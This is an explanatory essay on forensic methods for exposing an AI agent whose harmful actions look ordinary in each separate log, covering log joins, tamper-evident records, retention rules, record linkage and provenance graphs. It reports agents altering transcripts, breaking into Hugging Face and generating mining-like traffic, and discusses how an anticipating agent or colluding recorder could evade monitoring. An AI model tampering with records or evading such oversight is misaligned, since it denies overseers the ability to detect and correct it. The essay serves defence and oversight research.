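# Joining records from many sources to expose an AI whose actions look normal in each one

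## What it means for an AI's actions to look normal in every single record

An AI could take a series of actions that together do harm, even though each one looks ordinary in the log that records it. Someone reading the logs one at a time would find nothing to report, but comparing them might reveal the harm, perhaps months later. Digital forensics uses stored data to establish what happened on a computer system and who or what caused it, often by comparing records that different systems kept for different reasons, such as a login record and a bank transfer. Investigators have begun to apply the same methods to AI systems that act on their own, but it is still unclear how likely these methods are to expose an AI that is hiding something.

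### Agents and the traces they leave

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) defines an AI agent as a computational entity that perceives its environment, reasons about what it observes and acts toward explicit goals with limited human oversight. Its core is a large language model, a program that produces text. Software around the model passes it an input, and the model selects a tool, such as a web browser or a command line. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, then the process repeats.

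Definitions of an AI agent differ between fields. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, set working thresholds without trying to settle the definition. It counted a product as an agent if the product could do most of a task independently, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, handle under-specified requests, and write to a computer as well as read from it. Write access matters most to an investigator, because an AI that changes other systems tends to leave entries in their records.

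A record source is one log or dataset kept by one system. For an agent, the fullest source is usually the transcript, which stores the inputs, outputs and tool calls of a single run, along with the reasoning text if the operator keeps it. Gruber and Hilgert studied the traces left by OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, by comparing copies of the disk made before and after each action. They found the most information in the transcripts. Each tool call there has an identifier, which is repeated in the call's result. The model's messages also include a cost breakdown and a count of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A separate runtime log records when each tool started and stopped under the same identifier, so a call that appears in that log but not in the transcript suggests tampering with the transcript. The reasoning text is less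 dependable because some providers release only a summary of it.

Other record sources lie outside the agent's own software. Network equipment logs the time and addresses of each connection. An identity system logs which account or credential requested access and whether the request succeeded. Billing files at a model provider or cloud company show how much computing each customer used. Third parties, such as the messaging service that carried an agent's message or the website it visited, also hold records. Few investigators can get all of these records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that a company deploying someone else's model can usually collect prompts, logs and tool-call traces but cannot inspect the model or its training data, and that an outside regulator may start with only inputs, outputs and timing.

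### Joins, and actions that only a join reveals

A join matches entries from two or more record sources that concern the same actor, object or event. The join key is the shared value used to match them, such as an account name, a hostname, a credential, or a tool-call identifier like OpenClaw's. In an example from *CUSTOS* (2026), a design for networks that keep evidence ready for investigators, one log entry may establish only that machine A accessed file B. Linking that entry to identity and policy records shows that the request came from identity X, on device Y with certificate Z, and that the system evaluated it under policy P. Tying the request to a particular human still requires corroborating evidence.

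An AI's actions are locally inconspicuous when they look ordinary in every record source, with each source examined alone. "Ordinary" means close to the baseline, the pattern of usual activity against which a reviewer compares an event. An agent's actions can meet this definition by accident, so the term doesn't imply intent. Whether they meet it also depends on how an organization divides up its records. If one system logged both file access and software releases, a reviewer could see from that log alone how the two are related.

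Almost any action looks normal in a record with little detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that notes an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so a harmless lookup and a theft would produce the same entry. Joining records can't recover an action that left no entry in any of them.

Suppose a company runs an agent that maintains its software. Over 20 days, the file server's log shows the agent's account opening a restricted folder on 10 days, which it has permission to do. The release system's log shows new versions of the company's public software going out on 10 days. Both rates are normal. An investigator then joins the two logs by date and finds that the account opened the folder on the same 10 days that new versions went out.

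If the two activities were independent, and every set of 10 release days equally likely, the number of possible sets would be

C(20, 10) = 20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

Only one of these sets matches the file-access days exactly, so the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 184,756. Independent activities would share 5 days on average, 8 or more about once in 87 cases, and 9 or more about once in 1,829.

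A shared work schedule would explain the match innocently. If the team behind both activities works on the project on just those 10 days, opening files and shipping releases each time, the match is certain and shows only when the team works. A partial overlap in schedules also greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose the team worked on 12 of the 20 days and neither activity could happen on the other 8. There are 66 ways to choose 10 days from 12, so the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 66, about 2,800 times higher than if both activities could happen on any of the 20 days. An investigator who compares thousands of pairs of logs will also find some striking matches by chance.

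The date is an imprecise key for joining the records, and a more precise one could decide between the explanations. If the release system stored a digital fingerprint of every file it shipped, and one fingerprint matched a document in the restricted folder, the work schedule would no longer explain what the investigator found.

*Let It Flow* (ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, 2025) describes a join by time made by a team training an agent on Alibaba Cloud servers. The cloud provider's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. They then matched the firewall's timestamps with their own system data and training traces, and found that the odd traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.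 The join established which actor carried out the actions (attribution) and shifted suspicion from an intruder to the team's own model. But the agent's actions had already stood out in at least one source, the firewall's records, and the case doesn't show whether anyone would have thought to make the join without the firewall's alerts.

### Noticing an action and reconstructing it

A live monitor has to judge each event with the information available at that moment. In the 20-day example, each activity takes place on half of the days, so if the two were independent, there would be a one in four chance of both happening on any given day. The first day they coincide would therefore look normal even to a monitor that reads both logs at once, and the pattern would look strange only after more days of records.

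Nian and colleagues describe what reviewers can do at each stage of an agent's life. Before deployment, they can inspect its code and settings but not its behaviour. While the agent runs, they can watch and block its actions only within the system that runs it. Afterwards, they can reconstruct events from evidence that survives in many systems, but they can no longer intervene or recreate evidence that nobody captured. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also distinguish forensics from continuous monitoring, and add that forensic findings, unlike those from monitoring, have to withstand challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contractual dispute.

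Gruber and Hilgert think personal agents make it more important to be able to reconstruct events afterward. Tool calls may run without the user confirming them, and their side effects can go unnoticed, so trust depends on later audit rather than on a person watching the session. They are concerned about an assistant that completes a harmless task while covertly passing on the underlying data. The user sees that the task is finished and has no reason to look further.

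An agent's actions can also be hard to reconstruct because the same request can leave different traces. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of standing tasks. OpenClaw also does not store the exact context that the model received before it acted, so an investigator who reruns the request may get a different trail. The variation also widens the baseline, since more patterns pass as ordinary when an agent has more ways of doing an ordinary task.

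### Four claims about a hidden AI

The view that joined records endanger a hidden AI contains four claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

1. Joins make locally inconspicuous actions visible.
2. An AI that wants to stay hidden must therefore foresee the joins.
3. It cannot do so reliably.
4. This is the main forensic threat to it.

"Wants" is shorthand for behaviour that tends to avoid discovery. Staufer and colleagues similarly caution that they use words such as "pursue" and "choose" without attributing human-like intentions to software.

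Some experimental evidence supports the idea that connecting records makes violations visible. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) tested a monitoring system on 12,000 empirical traces and 5,000 synthetic ones. The paper concludes that rule violations become visible only through the lineage that connects one agent's actions to another's, whereas the rival tools in its comparison checked each agent or network boundary separately. The paper notes that this conclusion rests on the four types of violation it tested. Catching known types of violation also doesn't show that the system would help an investigator who does not yet know what to look for.

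The claim about foresight holds only where the records are sound, someone joins them and the combination stands out. An AI might stay hidden without foreseeing anything, because nobody joins the records or because its actions look ordinary in combination too. It might also be able to influence the records.

An AI may be unable to predict reliably how investigators will join records, because it acts before they choose their questions. They may also have datasets and methods that did not exist when it acted. Whether this gives investigators a decisive advantage depends on how many different joins are plausible and how much the AI knows about the organizations that hold the records.

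Even if the rest of the argument holds, joining records may not be the main forensic threat to such an AI. People might more often catch it by reading its reasoning text, by examining the model's internal workings, or because someone noticed the damage and complained.

If the claims hold, an AI that escapes notice at first can still be caught for as long as the records last. That might deter it, if it expects a later search and would lose more from being discovered than it gains from the action. Even if it isn't deterred, late discovery might limit the harm, because an operator can still withdraw credentials, undo changes and check other copies of the same model. Neither benefit helps much when the damage is complete and irreversible before anyone looks.

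The first part of the opposing view is that a capable AI could model its investigators. In *HANSARD*, a proposed architecture for investigating groups of agents, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) include among their adversaries an "anticipating agent", which acts knowing that it is being observed and that someone will reconstruct its behaviour later. They warn that in such systems "the monitored can model the monitor", and that the suspected agents produce the record investigators rely on. Such an agent could spread a harmful act over many interchangeable agents, so that removing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. *HANSARD* is a design and a threat model, however. It shows that careful engineers think the possibility is worth defending against, but it does not measure how well any existing AI predicts an investigation.

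The other part is that most joins are never made. Nian and colleagues judge that in most deployed agent systems nobody can say with confidence what happened, whether it complied with policy or who was responsible. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes how a security team fails to reconstruct events when logs are unstructured, incomplete and scattered across separate streams. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, several security layers produced signals that were not combined during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

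These two objections are independent. If nobody joins the records, an AI gains nothing by modelling its investigators, and a clumsy AI may escape detection as easily as a clever one. But if the records survive, someone could still join them months later, and the AI has to act without knowing which records someone will eventually join.

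## Keeping records that the AI cannot alter or outlast

An investigator who joins records months after an event can use only those that have survived, and needs to know whether anyone has changed them. The investigator therefore starts by listing the record sources and finding out who can write to each one, who can delete from it and how long its entries last. It's best to do this before any incident, while there is still time to start keeping any missing records.

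The table below is an invented inventory for the company in the earlier example, whose agent maintains its software.

| Record source | Who can write to it | Who can delete from it | How long entries last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's transcript | The agent's software, and any program running under the agent's account | The agent's account and company administrators | Until someone deletes them |
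| File server log | The file server and company administrators | Company administrators | 90 days |
| Release system log | The release system and company administrators | Company administrators | 1 year |
| Model provider's billing file | The provider | The provider | 2 years |

Two record sources count as independent only if no one actor controls both. The file server and the release system are separate machines, but anyone with an administrator's password could edit both logs to match, and the match would then be no evidence that they were accurate. Suppose an agent had a 10% chance of gaining control of each log. It would control both 1% of the time if the two chances were unrelated, but 10% of the time if one password opened both logs. The billing file is independent of the company's logs because nobody at the company can edit it, but it contains much less detail and may show only that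 the agent used an unusual amount of computing on a certain day.

Many organizations forward log entries from each machine to a central server within seconds, so an intruder who later takes over the machine can't change what it has already sent. But the central copy includes any false entries the machine sent, and whoever controls the central server can change everything on it. The US Office of Management and Budget tried to limit both risks with *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021), a memorandum known as M-21-31. It required federal agencies to forward logs in near real time and back them up promptly, for example to media that can be written only once. It also allowed only people who needed to modify log files for their jobs to do so, and required an alert whenever logging stopped unexpectedly.

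### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has changed what is stored in it, and it is complete if nothing is missing. A log with perfect integrity may still lack an important entry.

Investigators can check integrity with a hash chain. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the data gives a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

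h(n) = H(h(n−1) ‖ e(n))

Here e(n) is the nth entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. If someone edits entry 41, its fingerprint changes, which changes the fingerprint of every later entry. An investigator recomputes the chain and compares the result with a saved copy of the latest fingerprint. That copy has to be kept where the log's controller can't reach it. Otherwise the controller could edit an entry, recompute all the later fingerprints and hand over a chain that looks unaltered.

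A hash chain also breaks if someone removes an entry from the middle. But it does not reveal an event that was never added, because the next entry attaches to the last one. Sequence numbers can reveal such omissions if a system numbers each event before the entry reaches anyone who might drop it.

Suppose a server numbers every tool call it handles, and the log contains entries 41, 42 and 44. The gap shows that the entry for call 43 is missing, but not what the call did or why the entry is gone. The call might have been a theft or a routine lookup, and its entry might have been deliberately deleted or lost in a network fault.

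The entries on either side of a missing one can still narrow the search. If entry 42 is timed at 14:03:10 and entry 44 at 14:03:55, call 43 happened within those 45 seconds, provided the clock was accurate and the server numbered the calls in order. The investigator can then check the same 45 seconds in other records, such as a network log, which might show a large upload.

A hash chain can help here too, if entry 43 joined the chain before it disappeared and each entry stores the fingerprint of the one before. Nobody can reconstruct entry 43 from its fingerprint, but if a possible copy turns up in a backup, the investigator can compute H(h(42) ‖ copy) and compare it with the h(43) stored in entry 44. If they match, the copy is identical to the original entry.

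Sequence numbers don't reveal every missing record. If someone deletes entry 43 and all later ones, the remaining numbers have no gap, and only a separate record of the highest number reached would expose the loss. An action that is never given a number leaves no gap either.

### What an agent leaves on its own machine

Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw deletes runtime log files more than 24 hours old, so an investigator has little time to check the transcript against them for signs of tampering. The deletion routine runs when the logging system starts, so restarting the assistant could destroy the evidence. Transcripts last longer. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript file and removes it from an index, but leaves it on the disk.

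The log and the transcript are on the same machine, where OpenClaw can run commands. If the operator hasn't confined those commands, the agent may be able to write to both records. A mismatch between them is therefore more informative than a match, because it shows that at least one is wrong or incomplete. A match could mean that both are accurate or that the same actor edited both.

The study also found traces that help establish what the agent knew and could do. Dated backups of the settings file show roughly which model and permissions it had at a given time. Because the transcript stores the agent's file edits, an investigator can rebuild earlier versions of the files it worked on, though not changes that a user made directly. Other agents may leave fewer traces. Gruber and Hilgert compared their findings with an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for running several agents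 together, which had recovered no reasoning text or structured records of tool calls. That was partly because AutoGen's runtime logging had fallen out of use and partly because the earlier researchers hadn't treated such records as evidence.

Running the agent again can't reliably fill a gap in the records. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every variable they could control and still couldn't make OpenClaw behave identically each time, for three reasons:

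- The model chooses its output partly at random.
- The text the model receives changes as the agent's memory and files change.
- Outside services give different responses at different times.

Settings files and folder layouts were the same on every run, but the reasoning text, the choice of tools and the agent's notes to itself varied. A rerun can therefore show only what the agent might have done in the missing call 43. The study covered one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, left out network traffic and didn't test how long the traces survive in practice.

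METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. That figure includes only the alterations METR could identify. A transcript therefore needs checking against other records, even when it is the most detailed source available.

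The investigation's records were also incomplete. After noting gaps in the earlier data, the investigators went back to OpenAI's offices in mid-August for a fuller set of transcripts. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another, but a small fraction of the activity related to the attack was still missing. They also depended on OpenAI, whose agents they were investigating, to supply the data.

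### Recording at points the agents cannot avoid

*HANSARD*, the proposed architecture for investigating groups of agents, moves the recording out of the agents' control. Sardianos and colleagues would place recorders at five points:

1. when an agent calls a model
2. when it calls a tool
3. when it sends a message to another agent
4. when it writes to memory
5. when it delegates a task

The recorders are not AI agents, and they can't take instructions from the content they record. Each one signs its entries with a key held in protected hardware, numbers the entries on each channel and links them in a hash chain. It also continually publishes fingerprints of its log to a public register that accepts additions but no changes, so someone who later rewrites the log can't change the published fingerprints to match. If entry 44 arrives without entry 43, the system can raise an alarm immediately,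 while there may still be time to find out what happened.

An agent could still cause harm through a channel that has no recorder, without leaving a gap in the record numbers. Before the system starts work, its operator would publish a signed list of which known channels have recorders and which don't. An investigator could later use the list to tell whether a missing record disappeared or nobody had arranged to make it.

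The design works less well against a recorder that is helping to hide the harm, because the recorder can ignore an event before numbering it, leaving both the numbering and the hash chain intact. Sardianos and colleagues claim that nothing inside the same trust domain (the systems under one party's control) can defeat such a recorder. It can be exposed only when its records conflict with those from another domain.

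Suppose a company's recorder shows 50 calls to an outside tool one day, and the tool provider's log shows 51. The difference reveals a problem, but investigators may need a third source to tell whether the company omitted a call or the provider invented one. If the company and the provider were colluding, they could make their totals agree. Under *HANSARD*, investigators could name a responsible party only if independent recorders in separate domains supported the finding and there was also evidence of what caused the harm.

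*HANSARD* is an untested design, which Sardianos and colleagues describe as "an architecture, not a system". Nobody has yet calibrated its measure of combined harm. Recording at all five points would slow the agents down, and the paper leaves open whether operators could tolerate the delay at the scale of a working business. But investigators can apply its argument about colluding recorders today, without building the whole system, by asking which records of the same event belong to a party that the suspected actor doesn't control.

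### How long the records last

An agent that can't alter a record may still be able to outlast it. Suppose a log keeps entries for 90 days and someone discovers an incident 120 days after it began. The entries from the first 30 days are already gone, and if automatic deletion runs for another 10 days before someone turns it off, 10 more days of entries disappear. The lost entries are often the most important ones, because they may have shown how the agent first gained access.

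An investigator can join two sources only as far back as both have kept records. In the invented inventory, the release log goes back a year but the file server log goes back only 90 days, so an investigator can compare them for the last 90 days at most.

Losing part of a pattern also weakens the statistical evidence. In the earlier 20-day example, the chance of a perfect match between independent activities was 1 in 184,756. Suppose those 20 days were days 21 to 40 of the incident. By day 120, the file server log would no longer cover the first 10. If five of the matching days were among the 10 that remained, the chance of a perfect match would rise to 1 in C(10, 5), or 1 in 252.

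US federal agencies now have to keep logs for less time than before. Under the 2021 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower to use. They had to keep full recordings of network traffic, which can contain the data sent as well as the addresses involved, for only 72 hours.

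OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) rescinded that memorandum on 22 May 2026, on the grounds that storing vast quantities of logs without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months, so that analysts can use them immediately, and retrievable for a year, though analysts may first have to restore them from an archive. The new memorandum isn't entirely consistent, because the highest level that agencies have a deadline to reach requires only three months of searchable logs.

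The change has already affected at least one service, Cloud.gov, a hosting platform for US government agencies. Its *M-21-31 compliance* page described 12 months of active storage and 18 months of cold storage, but its *Retention policy* now gives six months searchable and 12 months retrievable. Under the new minimum, an investigator can no longer count on finding a 14-month-old entry.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act covers the logs automatically generated by AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers of these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organizations that deploy the systems.

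None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their starting date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The articles do not require logs to be kept for agents outside the high-risk categories. The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order operators it supervises to retain data, but such an order cannot recover data that has already been deleted.

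Sardianos and colleagues consider six months short compared with how long intruders stay undetected and how long lawsuits take. They suggest keeping the published fingerprints for years, which costs little, even when the full entries are deleted sooner. If another organization later produced a copy of an entry, the fingerprints could confirm that it was authentic, but they couldn't restore an entry that nobody had kept.

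Some evidence disappears before any of these periods begins. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the model's internal activity and the exact text it was processing exist only briefly, and that operators rarely save them. They advise investigators to start with the shortest-lived evidence they can reach. A company using another firm's model can take a snapshot of its logs and the documents its agent draws on, and freeze its settings. An outside investigator can at least record the model's stated version, but this may be of limited use because a provider can update a model without telling anyone, and no standard way yet exists to prove which version was running.

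## Linking records from different systems into one chain of events

Once an investigator has trustworthy records, they need to work out which entries concern the same event and which events led to others. Inside one organization this usually takes four steps: correct the clocks, match the entries that share an exact join key, estimate how likely a match is where no such key exists, and put the events in causal order. Mistakes in the early steps carry over into the later ones.

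In the earlier example, a company's agent opened a restricted folder on the same 10 days that the company released new software. Suppose the investigator then found a restricted document inside one of the releases by matching its digital fingerprint. The match shows where the document ended up, but not who put it there or how.

### Aligning the clocks

Two machines rarely give the same moment exactly the same timestamp. One clock may be a few seconds slow, or one log may use local time while the other uses Coordinated Universal Time. Systems may also record different moments of the same event. If one stamps an upload when it starts and another when it finishes, their timestamps for a 40-second upload will be 40 seconds apart even if both clocks are correct.

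An investigator can measure the difference between two clocks from any exchange that both machines logged, because a message can't arrive before it leaves. Suppose the agent's machine logs a request to the file server at 10:00:00.0 and the server's reply at 10:00:00.4. The file server logs the same request at 09:59:58.5 and its reply at 09:59:58.7. Let θ be the server's clock minus the agent's clock, in seconds.

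- The request arrived after it left, so θ is at most 58.5 − 60.0 = −1.5.
- The reply also arrived after it left, so θ is at least 58.7 − 60.4 = −1.7.

The server's clock is therefore between 1.5 and 1.7 seconds slow. If the investigator adds 1.6 seconds to its timestamps, the remaining error is at most 0.1 seconds.

A single measurement of a clock's error isn't enough for a long period, because clocks drift. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains about 1.7 seconds a day and 52 seconds a month. The investigator needs several measurements and can estimate the correction for the times between them. A sudden jump in the error might come from a routine adjustment or from someone resetting the clock. Anyone with full control of a machine can change its clock, so the best reference is a machine that the suspected actor couldn't reach.

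Some uncertainty about timestamps always remains. If two events are recorded 0.7 seconds apart and each timestamp could be wrong by half a second, the investigator can't tell from the timestamps which event came first. The investigator should treat the order as unknown until other evidence settles it.

### Matching exact keys

Exact matching works well when two systems store the same identifier, such as a tool-call number or a file fingerprint. The most common problem is inconsistent formatting, which is easy to fix. For example, one log may have "build-07" where another has the same machine's full network name. A change in an identifier's meaning is harder to notice.

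Company networks often reassign internal addresses. If an address belonged to the agent's machine until 14:00 and to an engineer's laptop afterwards, a join on the address alone would attribute the engineer's later traffic to the agent. The investigator needs the log of address assignments and has to join on both address and time. Operating systems reuse process numbers in the same way.

A key can also match correctly without identifying the actor. If the agent and two engineers share a service account, any of the three could be responsible for each entry under that account name.

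In *SecLog-Bench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test of log analysis from simulated attacks and ran into several of these problems. They simultaneously collected application logs, network traffic, and host audit logs, which show what programs asked the operating system to do. The records still didn't line up, because a single request to an application could correspond to many operating-system calls, and the addresses in the network traffic sometimes differed from those on the host because equipment in between had translated them. The researchers therefore had their software record extra values during each attack, including which process wrote each log entry, where each request began and ended, and which translated address matched which original.

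That is much easier in a laboratory than in a real investigation. An investigator who arrives months later can undo the address translation only if the organization kept a record of it, so translation records belong on the list of sources to start keeping before an incident.

Matching one entry to many can also distort totals. Suppose a request that moved 2 megabytes matches 30 operating-system calls. A simple join produces 30 rows, each listing 2 megabytes, and an investigator who adds up the column will report a transfer of 60 megabytes.

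### Estimating uncertain matches

Many entries share no exact key. A network log might give an upload's time and size and the version of the software that sent it, but no account name. The investigator then needs record linkage, which estimates the probability that two entries belong to the same actor or event. The standard method comes from a 1969 paper by the statisticians Fellegi and Sunter.

The method starts with the odds of a match before anyone compares the entries. It then adjusts those odds for each field using two probabilities. The probability that the field agrees when both entries come from the same actor is m, and the probability that it agrees when they come from different actors is u. Each agreeing field multiplies the odds by m/u:

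posterior odds = prior odds × (m₁/u₁) × (m₂/u₂) × (m₃/u₃)

A field that nearly always agrees when two records come from the same actor, and rarely agrees otherwise, has a high ratio and is strong evidence of a match, while one that agrees for almost everyone adds little evidence.

Suppose a larger company runs 10,000 agents, one of which made the upload. Each agent has one entry in the tool-call log that might record the upload. The prior odds that any given agent made it are 1 to 9,999. The investigator compares one agent's entry with the upload and finds that all three fields agree.

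| Field that agrees | m | u | m/u | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, within five seconds | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | about 0.1 to 1 |
| File size | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | about 8.6 to 1 |
| Software version | 0.98 | 0.2 | 4.9 | about 42 to 1 |

A match on time alone is probably false. Only 1 in 1,000 wrong agents would match the time, but there are 9,999 wrong agents, so about 10 would match by chance. On average, only 0.02 wrong agents would match on all three fields. The final odds of 42 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 98% that the match is correct.

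A field that disagrees multiplies the odds by (1 − m)/(1 − u) instead. For the time field that is 0.05/0.999, or about 0.05. This is why clock errors have to be corrected before the records are compared. With an uncorrected six-second error, the true pair could fail the five-second test, and its odds would then drop from 42:1 to about 1:450 even though the size and version still agreed.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fields are independent. For example, among pairs from different actors, agreement on time mustn't make agreement on file size more likely. But suppose many agents run the same backup job at the same moment each night and upload files of the same size. Half of the wrong agents that match on time might then also match on size, rather than 1 in 100. The ratio for file size drops from 90 to 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the final odds drop to about 0.84 to 1. The link that looked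 98% certain is now more likely wrong than right. If the job also requires a particular software version, a match on version adds almost no evidence, and the odds fall to about 0.17 to 1.

Investigators often assume independence partly because dependence is difficult to model. *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) explains that a model with every possible dependence usually has too many unknown values to estimate, though log-linear models can include some dependences. An investigator with plenty of records can also count how often entries from different agents agree on all three fields, and use that figure in place of the three separate values of u.

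*Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) describes the usual way to estimate these probabilities, the expectation-maximization algorithm. It starts from rough values of m and u, uses them to estimate which pairs match, recalculates the values from those estimates, and repeats. The final values reflect how often each field usually agrees, so if an actor deliberately changed a field, m will be too high for the pair the investigator cares about, and the disagreement will count too heavily against the true match.

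The investigator must then decide how to use each score. Fellegi and Sunter's rule sorts pairs into links, possible links and non-links, and people review the possible links by hand. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) sets out Fellegi and Sunter's proof that, for given error rates, no other rule leaves fewer possible links. Choosing the cut-offs still takes some judgement, according to *Analysis of Linked Files*. A lower cut-off might be fine for deciding which entries to read next, but it would be a poor basis for naming the agent responsible.

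The original method also scores each pair separately, so it can link one upload to several agents. If two agents' entries agree equally well with the upload and only one agent made it, neither can have more than a 50% probability of being the right match, even if the formula gives each a higher one. One common remedy, according to *A Bayesian Approach to Linking Data Without Unique Identifiers* (2020), is to accept the most probable pair, remove both entries from the pool and repeat until no remaining pair reaches the cut-off. This would choose arbitrarily between two equally good candidates, so an investigator should keep both.

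Uncertainty accumulates along a chain. If a reconstruction depends on five links, each with odds of 42 to 1 in favor of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is about 89%. The fields used to link records can also be text. Researchers have used language models to link pseudonymous accounts through what their owners wrote.

### Ordering events by cause

Matching shows which entries belong together, but an investigator also needs to know which events led to others. A provenance graph represents processes, files, accounts and connections as points, and each edge between them shows what acted on what and when. In 2003, Samuel King and Peter Chen of the University of Michigan published BackTracker, a tool that made this approach practical for investigating intrusions.

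BackTracker builds a graph from one suspicious object, such as an altered file, by reading the operating system's log backwards. At each event, it checks whether the event could have affected anything already in the graph. If so, it adds the object responsible, along with the latest time at which events involving that object could have mattered.

The table below applies the method to the company's release package, assuming that the earlier steps have already merged the logs from different machines.

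| Time | Event | What happens when tracing back from the package |
|---|---|---|
| 10:06 | The agent's process reads an email | Ignored, because it came too late to affect the package |
| 10:05 | A backup program reads the package | Ignored, because reading the package didn't change it |
| 10:04 | The build program writes the package | The build program joins the graph |
| 10:03 | The build program reads a temporary file | The temporary file joins the graph |
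| 10:02 | The agent's process writes the temporary file | The agent's process joins the graph |
| 10:01 | The agent's process reads the restricted document | The document joins the graph |

The graph now contains a path from the document through the agent's process, the temporary file and the build program to the package. Each of these events could be routine in its own log. The investigator found them by following connections back from the package, which didn't require any of them to look unusual.

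An edge shows only that one thing could have affected another. Many edges are false dependencies, meaning that nothing relevant passed along them. If the agent's process had read 200 files before 10:02, the graph would include all 200 in the same way as the restricted document. If each of those files came from a process that had read 200 others, going back another step could add 40,000 more. BackTracker's time limits remove some false dependencies but not these, because all the reads happened early enough to have had an effect.

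Later systems cut the graph down in different ways:

- ProTracer (2016) divides a long-running process into smaller units of work, so that an output depends only on what the same unit handled or received from another.
- NoDoze (2019) scores chains of events by how rarely similar ones occurred in the past and keeps the unusual ones.
- DEPCOMM (2022) groups closely related processes and summarizes each group, which leaves an analyst less to read.

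Pruning by rarity suits a search for something that stands out. It is riskier when each of an AI's actions looks normal on its own, because the common-looking edges it removes may be the ones that show how the document moved.

Dividing a process into units is also harder for an AI agent than for a web server. The model's output can depend on anything still in its input or memory files, so a document it read on Monday could affect a file it writes on Friday. Each tool call has its own identifier, but treating each call as a separate unit would remove that dependency from the graph. Keeping every such connection brings back the original problem, because almost everything the agent wrote would then be linked to almost everything it had read. An investigator can narrow down the connections by comparing contents, as with the matching fingerprint for the restricted document.

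### Finding a starting point

BackTracker needs someone to supply the suspicious object. Newer detectors try to find it automatically, usually by learning what a provenance graph looks like during normal activity and flagging whatever differs. Their published scores are often nearly perfect, but they do much worse on data from real companies.

In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five such detectors (Magic, Flash, Orthrus, Kairos and Nodlink) on data from two commercial security services with about 15,000 users between them. They scored each detector by AUC, which measures how well it ranks malicious items above harmless ones. A perfect score is 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. The detectors averaged 61% on a real cryptocurrency-mining attack and 57% on a real theft of information. In the mining case, their scores ranged from 39%, which is worse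 than chance, to 92%.

A good ranking doesn't guarantee useful alerts. In a test attack on an isolated Windows machine, Orthrus scored 97% for ranking, but with its standard settings it flagged only 1 of the 44 malicious items, along with about three harmless ones. Kairos, which the researchers had adapted to flag individual items, found 42 of the 44 but also flagged 2,821 harmless ones, so an analyst would have to examine about 68 flagged items for each malicious one. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) likewise criticizes the field's near-perfect scores, from which an operator can't tell how often a detector raises an alert.

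Ordinary activity caused much of the difficulty. In a widely used test dataset, over 96% of processes had previously unseen behaviour in less than a fifth of their log entries. On a real machine, this was true of only about 65% of processes, and for about 20% every entry was new. When harmless activity kept changing, three of the five detectors wrongly flagged more than 23% of it. Xiao and colleagues' own method reduced the false-alarm rate from about 25% to about 10%, which cut the manual work by two thirds.

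They also point out that an attacker may already be inside a system when the detector starts learning, so the detector treats the attack as normal. A company's own AI agent could easily be in that position, because it has legitimate access from its first day and its habits become part of the baseline.

Even a correct alert may not help an investigator much. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, found that several detectors noticed attacks but didn't identify enough of the processes involved to support an investigation. All of this work concerns conventional intrusions. It suggests that provenance graphs are currently better at explaining a known suspicious event than at finding one, and they may not be any better at finding suspicious actions by an AI that already has permission to use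 the system.

### The ROME case

In the Alibaba training incident described earlier, the joined records again explained a lead that came from elsewhere, in this case from firewall alerts. The agent was ROME, a model that Alibaba's researchers were training to carry out long tasks with software tools.

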